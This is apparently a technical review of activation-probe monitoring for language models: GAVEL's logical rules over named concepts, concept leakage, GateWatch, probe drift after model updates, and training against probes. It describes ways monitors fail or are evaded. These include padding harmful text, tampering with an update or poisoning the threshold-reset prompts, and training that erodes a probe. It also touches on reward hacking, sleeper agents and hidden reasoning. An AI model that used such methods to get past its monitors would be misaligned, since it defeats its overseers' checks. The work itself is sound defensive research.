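GAVEL calls its named concepts cognitive elements, and its first version has 23 of them. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click something or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviors, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, including taxation and personal information.

For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote short example texts, 300 of which were used to train the detector. One example for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me." The monitored model is told to think about making threats while revising this sentence, and the system records the model's activations as it writes the revision. This produced more accurate detectors than having the model only read the examples.

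The recorded activations are the outputs of the attention step, not the full vector h. For the open model Mistral-7B, the researchers joined the outputs of 14 middle and later layers into 57,344 numbers per token.

The detector that turns these numbers into elements is a recurrent network, not a linear probe. It reads five tokens at a time, carries a running summary from one token to the next, and produces a probability for each of the 23 elements. With three layers of 256 units, it has more than 40 million weights, whereas 23 linear probes on the same input would have about 1.3 million. The exact results about linear probes don't apply to it. The framework accepts any classifier, so linear probes could replace the recurrent network, but the published evaluation doesn't use them.

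The system then keeps a record of which elements have appeared:

$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if element } c \text{ passed its threshold at any of the last } N \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, N usually covers the whole conversation. A rule is a logical formula over this record, built from "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). When the formula becomes true, the system can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer its activations.

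### The phishing rule at work

The rule for phishing is

$$c_8 \wedge (c_2 \vee c_6 \vee c_{20})$$

where c₈ is "create content", c₂ is "click/enter", c₆ is "provide/give" and c₂₀ is "personal information". Suppose a user asks for the email from a bank's IT desk that appeared in the first example of misuse, and the detector responds to the model's reply as follows:

| Part of the reply | Elements detected | Elements present so far | Value of the rule |
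|---|---|---|---|
| Here is the email you asked for. | c₈ | c₈ | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 0 |
| We have noticed unusual activity. | none | c₈ | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 0 |
| Click the link below | c₂ | c₂, c₈ | 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 1 |
| and enter your password. | c₆, c₂₀ | c₂, c₆, c₈, c₂₀ | 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 1 ∨ 1) = 1 |

The rule fires at the word "link" or shortly after, before the model has mentioned a password. The log can record which rule fired, which two elements made it true and which tokens triggered them. A plain misuse probe would produce only a score above a threshold.

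The rule also fires on the sample phishing email for a training course, because that email contains the same instructions. Read literally, it fires on a newsletter with a registration link as well. The record covers the whole conversation, so the two elements can come from unrelated messages. For example, the rule fires if the model writes a poem and, an hour later, tells the user to click "Save".

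### What a person can check in the logic

The rule has four inputs, so there are 16 possible combinations, and seven of them trigger it. A person can go through all 16 in a minute, which easily meets Lipton's standard of simulatability. Reading the rule can also expose mistakes of a kind that nobody would find by reading a weight vector. Rozenfeld and colleagues give a version of the phishing rule in words, in which the second instruction is "grant". Their list of elements labels "grant/approve" as c₅, but the formula contains c₆. The list also gives "go somewhere" the same definition as "download/install".

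The readability doesn't come from using logic instead of arithmetic. The phishing rule is equivalent to a weighted sum,

$$s = 3c_8 + c_2 + c_6 + c_{20} - 4$$

with an alarm at zero or above. Without c₈ the score is at most −1, and with it any one of the others is enough. So this rule is itself a linear classifier, and what makes it readable is that it has four inputs with names.

Some facts about the nine rules also follow from the formulas alone. Every rule needs at least two elements, so one mistaken element in an otherwise empty record cannot cause an alarm. None of the rules uses "not", so detecting more elements can never turn an alarm off. If the record covers the whole conversation, an attacker therefore cannot undo a detection by adding text after the harmful passage.

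The policy also controls the verdict, which is less common than it sounds. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors meant to check text against written regulations. In the paper's example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A deployed text classifier flagged the violation, but still flagged the case after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or deleted it. Some of the classifiers never receive the rule. One that does cited the position of the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. Activation probes had the same defect, while step-by-step reasoning by a language model avoided it.

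In GAVEL, by contrast, deleting c₂ from the phishing rule always changes the verdict wherever c₂ decided it. But a policy can use only the 23 elements on GAVEL's list, none of which can express a limit of 90 days.

### Results on synthetic and ordinary conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues for each, 50 of which the researchers set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. GPT-5 checked them. The main comparison was with a plain activation classifier, which used the same kind of activations but learned the nine misuse categories directly:

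| Detector on Mistral-7B | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positives, related dialogues | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain activation classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The first three columns of figures, which are averages over the nine categories, favor GAVEL. But more than half of the classifier's average false positive rate comes from phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues. The classifier did better than GAVEL on SQL injection (malicious database commands) and tax scams. It also trained only on malicious dialogues, and adding hard negatives like those used for the Gemini probes might have removed much of its disadvantage.

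On UltraChat and DialogSum, two public collections of ordinary conversation, the classifier raised fewer false alarms than GAVEL. GAVEL's false alarm rate of 8.8% on UltraChat would mean 88,000 alarms in a million harmless conversations, which is far too many for a system that interrupts users. The rate is probably high partly because any of the nine rules can fire on an ordinary conversation. If each fired on about 1% of conversations, and mostly on different ones, the total would be close to 9%.

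The long record adds to the problem. Suppose an element fires by mistake on 0.01% of five-token segments, independently each time. In a conversation of 5,000 tokens, the chance that it fires at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If all four elements in the phishing rule had this error rate and none was truly present, the rule would fire on about 2.5% of conversations. If the model was in fact writing something, c₈ would be present, and the rule would fire on 26%. Joining elements with "and" reduces false alarms only when those elements are not already present for harmless reasons.

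The GAVEL team built a tool that uses language models to write new elements, rules and example texts from a description of the misuse. With elements made this way, GAVEL caught 97% of politically risky examples from one outside dataset but only 76% of requests for phishing guidance from another. Its false positive rate for e-commerce scams was 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment that tested which activations to use.

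The tests in other languages are better evidence that the elements represent more than keywords. The researchers trained the detector on English examples and tested it on four of the misuse categories in Spanish and Mandarin. Recall for phishing was 95% in English and Spanish and 86% in Mandarin. Recall for tax scams was higher in Spanish and Mandarin than in English.

GPT-4, given only the text and the same definitions, was about as good as GAVEL at detecting undisguised misuse. When the researchers surrounded the harmful passages with harmless chatter, GPT-4's average recall fell to 23% while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. They attribute the difference to monitoring the model's internal states, but part of it must come from GAVEL's record of detected elements, since an element that has appeared stays marked as present however much chatter follows. A text classifier that checked each passage separately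 and kept a record of every alarm might resist padding too. Nobody tested attacks on the elements, such as searching for a way to run a tax scam without setting off "threaten". Rozenfeld and colleagues expect this to be hard but leave it to future work.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The phishing rule flagged none of its 500 related harmless dialogues. If any of these included a harmless email with a link to click, the rule should have fired, because the definition of c₂ covers any instruction to click a link or button. A detector that ignored such emails would have learned something narrower than its definition, perhaps "click, in a suspicious context". Rozenfeld and colleagues refer at one point to "harmful directives". A narrower detector would make the system more accurate, but the readable rule would no longer describe what the system does.

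Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, such a model has two parts. An encoder g predicts named concepts from the input, and a second classifier f predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For example, a bird classifier might first predict wing color and beak shape, and then the species. GAVEL has the same form, except that a person writes f.

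Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with handwritten digits, where the task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even. In a version where the only concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", the correct answer to both is no for the other eight digits. Four of those eight are odd, so correct yes-or-no answers can't be used to tell which of them are odd. But the encoder produces probabilities, so it may give a 7 slightly different scores from an 8, and f can learn to use the difference.

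*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer in bits, c is the true concept and ĉ is the predicted probability. For the eight digits, the uncertainty given c is 1 bit. If the probabilities make it possible to identify odd digits with 90% confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits have leaked.

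GAVEL closes two of the routes for leakage. Its rules normally use yes-or-no elements instead of probabilities, and because a person sets the rules, no second classifier can learn to exploit stray information. GAVEL also offers a graded score for each rule, based on the elements' probabilities, which slightly reopens the first route. Even the yes-or-no elements can still leak information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept having more information about the answer than the true concept has. If 100 phishing emails and 100 newsletters all tell the reader to click a link, the true concept "click" is present in every one and has no information about which are phishing. If a detector for "click" fires on 95 of the phishing emails and none of the newsletters, its output has 0.86 bits of information about which are phishing,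 out of a possible 1.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that this kind of leakage doesn't directly affect a model's performance, so accuracy tests won't reveal it. It shows up when people correct the model's concepts. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leaky models then behave erratically, and the corrections can make their answers worse. For example, a reviewer who corrects the detector for missing "click" in a newsletter will cause a false phishing alarm.

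*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing all leakage, which confines a model to its named concepts, can make it much less accurate. The phishing attack differs from the training course in its malicious purpose, but none of the four elements in the phishing rule represents that purpose. If the system does distinguish the two, elements named for something else must be carrying information about purpose.

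### Testing the elements one at a time

The best argument for GAVEL's approach is that small concepts are easier to test than "harm". A tester can give the threat detector a hundred threats and a hundred polite requests, and people will mostly agree about which are which. GAVEL's design suits this kind of testing because each set of example texts isolates one element, and the researchers used 20 verified dialogues per element in setting the thresholds.

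Testing each detector separately also puts limits on a rule's error rates. The tax scam rule, "threaten" ∧ "taxation", fires only when both detectors fire. If each detector catches 95% of the scams, the rule catches at least 90%, because the two detectors together miss at most 10%. If "threaten" fires on at most 5% of harmless conversations about tax, the rule flags at most 5% of them. A single harm probe has no parts to test, so its error rates can't be calculated this way. The detectors still have to be tested on conversations like those in live use.

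The tax rule also shows how much can depend on one element. An accountant's chatbot may correctly warn that a late tax return will lead to a penalty. Taxation is present, so the verdict depends entirely on whether "threaten" fires. GAVEL's definition of a threat includes intimidation about legal or tax consequences, and a person reading the rule can't tell whether the detector counts an honest warning as a threat. Finding out requires testing it on matched pairs of threats and warnings, as with any misuse probe.

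Twenty dialogues are too few for that. A detector that is right on all 20 could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. These dialogues were also used to set the thresholds, so they aren't an independent test. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without a mistake for each element, or 69,000 for all 23. The work is more useful than it would be for a single probe, since four of the nine rules use "create content" and new rules could reuse it.

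Isolating the elements also mislabels some training texts. Each text counts as positive for its own element and negative for the other 22. But the example "You will regret this unless you pay me" is also a demand for money, so training penalizes the detector for flagging that demand. The damage seems limited, because 54% of the test dialogues contained tokens on which the detector found several elements at once.

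The elements are not all small, either. The researchers' rule for a test on covert advertising in medical advice includes "being deceptive". The system caught 73% of the cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4, but the rule can also fire on "promoting" without any deception. Including deception in a rule doesn't make it easier to establish what a model believes or intends.

A shared rule over probe outputs can also give different results on different models, whereas a YARA rule gives the same result for everyone who runs it on the same file. In slides for the ICLR conference, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) show model owners combining public rules, such as a government standard, with private ones. The owners can share the rules and the example texts, but each has to train a detector on their own model. The same texts and rules worked on models from four families, though smaller or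 weaker models sometimes had noisier activations. Two companies could therefore adopt the same rule against threats but have detectors that classify different texts as threats.

### Choosing the features first and naming them afterwards

Rules over named inputs don't require a recurrent network. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder latents as inputs, and each latent is in effect a small linear probe. The only other components are a record of where each latent fired and a few logic gates.

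Their system ranks each candidate input b by how differently it behaves in the two groups of training examples,

$$r = \left| P(b = 1 \mid \text{positive}) - P(b = 1 \mid \text{negative}) \right|$$

and keeps the highest. It then builds candidate rules in three ways and chooses the most accurate one below a size limit. One method fits a logistic regression, rounds the weights to whole numbers and uses chip-design software to turn the sum into logic. If the weights are 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 3, the result is b₁ ∧ (b₂ ∨ b₃).

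Across 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, these rules used an average of 3.8 latents and 3.5 gates and were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,000 or so latents. However, the rules could draw on every layer and token, while the probe used only the last token at one layer. With the same restriction, rules of up to five gates did 7.6 points worse than the probe. Logic can also express combinations that a weighted sum cannot. For example, a single "exclusive or" gate can compute the secret bit in Jayabahu's game from the prescribed answer and the user's role.

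GateWatch chooses latents before attaching descriptions to them, and some latents have no clear meaning. In GAVEL, the name comes before training, which may not capture what the name describes. Like GateWatch, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from existing parts of the model. It selects single neurons by their descriptions and other readable evidence, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

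GateWatch selects latents by how well they predict the label, so it will pick up shortcuts in the training data as readily as an ordinary probe does. But a rule has only about four inputs, and Spanioli and David found shortcuts in their datasets by reading the rules. If a shortcut has a recognizable description, an auditor can see it before running any of the tests for wording, then remove that input and rebuild the rule.

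## Rechecking a probe when the model changes

A hand-written rule over named elements can still apply after a model update, but the detectors it relies on may stop working. An update changes the activation the model computes for a given text, so a detector's weights w now multiply different numbers. A keyword rule or a separate text classifier uses only the text, so its output for a given text stays the same whichever model it monitors.

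The toy phishing probe has w = (1.0, 2.0, 0.8) and b = −0.5. It gave the bank email, with h = (0.9, −0.2, 1.5), a score of 1.2 and the course request, with h = (0.4, −0.6, 0.75), a score of −0.7. Suppose a new version of the model swaps the first two entries of every activation and rearranges its matrices to match. The bank email now scores 2.3 and the course request 0.3, so the probe flags both. The chatbot's replies are exactly the same as before, so testing them could not reveal the problem.

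Real updates are usually less drastic because developers start from the old weights. But a successor's activation vectors can have a different length, as Gemma 3's do compared with Gemma 2's, and the old probe cannot run on them.

Text classifiers also change between versions. For example, successive releases of Llama Guard changed the list of hazards it covers. But a chatbot's owner can update the chatbot and its text classifier at different times, whereas every update to the chatbot changes the activations the probe reads.

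### How well old probes carry over

The most encouraging results come from Tsatsos, who trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on text from its R1 model. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

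A rotation of that size costs less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. In the simplest case, a rotation of 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of that separation, which still gives an AUROC of 0.90. The DeepSeek models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than their rotations predicted. Part of the movement was probably at right angles to w, where it cannot affect the score. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor test of whether a probe still works.

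Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them to the updated models after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% of cases.

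The losses also depended on what the probe was supposed to detect. The table covers all twelve updates:

| Property | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

A probe can keep working after training targets the property it detects. Some of the updates trained the models to handle personal information differently, but others trained refusals, and the refusal probes barely changed.

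Duan's probes read a single token at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens at a well-chosen layer, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a median loss of about 0.009 after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with Duan's 0.037. They could not explain the difference.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

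Shire and Kim's main finding is that a probe can keep its AUROC and still become unusable. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold to the next version of the model. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. Four of the tests show the range:

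| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Attacks caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last step of training | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

After the first update, the probe flagged 15% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. (The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) After the third update, the probe missed almost two thirds of attacks, a failure that its AUROC did not show.

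As with Tsatsos's probes on OR-Bench, the scores can shift while their ranking stays much the same. If the harmless scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and roughly follow a bell curve, the false positive rate at threshold T is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of those prompts. If a model update raises every score by 1, AUROC stays the same, but the same threshold flags 9% of harmless prompts. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it flags 13%.

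Changes in the mean and spread explained most of what Shire and Kim observed. In 63 tests whose outcomes they predicted in advance, predictions based on these changes were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90% of the time, but only 77% of the time in the 22 tests where the rate moved appreciably. A small nonlinear probe had the same problem in seven of nine tests and the linear probe in eight, so the linear probe's simple formula is not the cause.

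Most of the drop in probe performance occurred in tests of updates from a base model to a chat model, but those tests also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

### A recheck procedure

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the update, save the weights, offset, threshold, layer, any scaling of the activations, and the template that formats a conversation for the model. Also save a fixed test set of harmless prompts resembling live traffic and labelled harmful prompts from every category the probe should catch.
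2. Run the test set through the old and new models and score both with the old probe. Compare AUROC, the false positive rate at the old threshold, and recall for each category.
3. Fit a new probe to the new model, using the original training examples and settings, and score it on the same test set.
4. Choose a threshold for whichever probe will go live, using harmless prompts that are not in the test set.

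Comparing the two probes on the new model helps to explain any loss:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The old direction still works | Keep the old probe and check its threshold |
| Poor | Good | The feature has moved | Use the new probe and repeat the tests for shortcuts |
| Poor | Poor | A linear probe at this layer no longer detects the property | Try a nonlinear probe, another layer, or a separate model |

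The middle row seems to be the most common case when a probe fails. In 42 cases that Duan examined, a new probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. But the new probe has different weights, so evidence that the old probe ignored alarming words doesn't apply to it. Both probes will score well on a test set that shares the training data's shortcuts. The frozen and refitted deception probes in Jayabahu's game showed how much two such probes can disagree on new cases.

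The test set needs to be fairly large. At a 1% false positive rate, a thousand harmless prompts produce about ten flags, and chance alone can easily make that five or fifteen. Checking a 0.1% target with the same relative precision takes ten times as many prompts.

Activations don't need to be identical when the model hasn't changed. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on a different type of GPU, the activations differed at 16 of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value. The chat template matters more. The chat version of Llama 3.1 adds a default block of system text that Llama 3 lacked, so a test without that block would not test what users encounter.

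Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, and in nine tests it brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. But it does not restore recall. After the worst Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35% of attacks, down from 40% before the update. The harmless prompts used to reset the threshold also need protection from tampering, because with a 1% target and a thousand prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When ten of the prompts were actually high-scoring attacks, the reset probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

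Duan tried a different repair, which estimates a matrix A that maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. It needs the same prompts run through both models but no labels. The result is still a linear probe, since

$$w \cdot (Ah) + b = (A^{\top}w) \cdot h + b$$

so an auditor can replace w with Aᵀw and check the arithmetic as before. By Duan's criteria, this repaired all 111 failed probes. But when Shire and Kim fitted such a map by ridge regression, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. The threshold has to be checked whichever repair the owner chooses.

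### When the model and the probe fail together

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so an input that makes the model fail may also make the probe fail. Suppose 5% of attacks get a harmful answer from the model, and the probe misses 10% of all attacks. If these failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the probe misses every attack that works on the model, 5% get past both, the same as with no probe.

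Changing a chatbot's weights can also weaken a probe that reads its activations, though it cannot weaken a separate text classifier. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful requests. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five training runs, without setting off checks on AUROC or on the probe's scores for harmless requests. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the attack, but Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing it.

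However, a probe can keep working when the model's behavior fails. The version of Llama 3 8B without refusals in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* complied with harmful requests, but a linear probe could still separate its harmful replies from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Shire and Kim also cite research on compressed models that found an unchanged probe AUROC does not guarantee that the model still refuses.

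A separate text classifier avoids the shared dependence but can only detect what the text shows. The sleeper-agent probe worked before the model had written any code, when a text classifier that didn't know the trigger would have had little evidence to use. Text may also become less informative because, as Booth reports, models can write down only some of their reasoning and increasingly work without writing it down. Text classifiers also fail in other ways, including the large drops in performance on unfamiliar attacks described earlier. Because probes and text classifiers have different weaknesses, there is good reason to combine them, as Anthropic does.

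Running the probe on a separate, frozen model that reads the chatbot's text would solve the version problem, because the detector would stay the same when the chatbot changes. But the probe would then be a text classifier with no access to the chatbot's own activations, and that access is the main reason to accept a probe that depends on the chatbot's version.

### Probes as a training signal

Some updates use a probe's output to change the model. In an early example, CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used a probe to discourage a model from telling users what they want to hear. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probe scores as rewards to reduce false statements, and reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

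Such training can make a probe uninformative while the unwanted behavior continues. Some researchers therefore oppose any training on a model's internals, and a commenter on the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that interpretability tools should be kept as a held-out test of alignment. Neel Nanda, who wrote the essay, defends the research. He argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so a probe does not have to be unbreakable if behaving well is easier than breaking it. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe.

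That is the method that worked best in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The researchers compared single probes with sets of 16, where an activation counts as bad if any probe in the set fires. Each kind came in a linear version and a nonlinear one. At every step the model wrote replies, and training penalized each probe whose score z was above −1:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; 1 + z_k)$$

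A second term limited how far the model drifted from its original answers to ordinary requests. The researchers then updated the probes on the changed model and repeated the process.

Training Qwen3-14B with a single linear probe raised its honesty from 0.47 to 0.63 on a test that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs. Sixteen nonlinear probes raised it to 0.70, and 16 linear ones to 0.75. The answers stayed coherent in the honesty training, but models trained against harmfulness often produced disrupted text and almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe's score penalized harmfulness without specifying what a good answer looks like.

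Linear probes newly fitted to the changed models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those on the original models. This shows that the changed models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless examples, and between dishonest and honest ones. Because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, the results do not show that a new probe would catch every harmful reply the models still gave. They also do not show that the original probe still worked.

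Goodfire, which sells access to interpretability tools, tested that in November 2026. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness training and compared it with their own method, which scored the replies using a difference of means on a frozen copy of the original model. Their method treated each score as a fixed reward for the text, so training could improve the score only by changing what the model wrote. The earlier method also directly adjusted the activations used to compute the score.

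| Model and training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Direct training on activations | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Direct training on activations | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
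| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward method preserved the original probe much better and reduced harmfulness further, but it led to more needless refusals. In longer runs it also produced moralizing passages and repeated refusals. Most settings had only one training run.

New linear probes still had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates of direct training. In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, which is worse than guessing, while new probes scored 0.83 to 0.87. An auditor using only the original probe would have misjudged which replies were harmful.

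The experiment on math puzzles with a forbidden answer file gave a similar result. All the probe-based penalties nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. When training could adjust the activations directly, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57. When training used the probe's score as a fixed reward, the accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. New probes reached at least 0.97 in every case.

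In these experiments, the property could usually still be read from the activations, but not always with the old weights. This makes it harder to keep a probe in reserve as an independent check. A second probe fitted by regularized logistic regression on the same examples and layer would be identical to the first, and using another layer may not help. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, direct training used only layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A text classifier is a safer reserve in one respect, because training the chatbot cannot change the score the classifier gives a particular text. The chatbot can still learn to write text that the classifier gets wrong.
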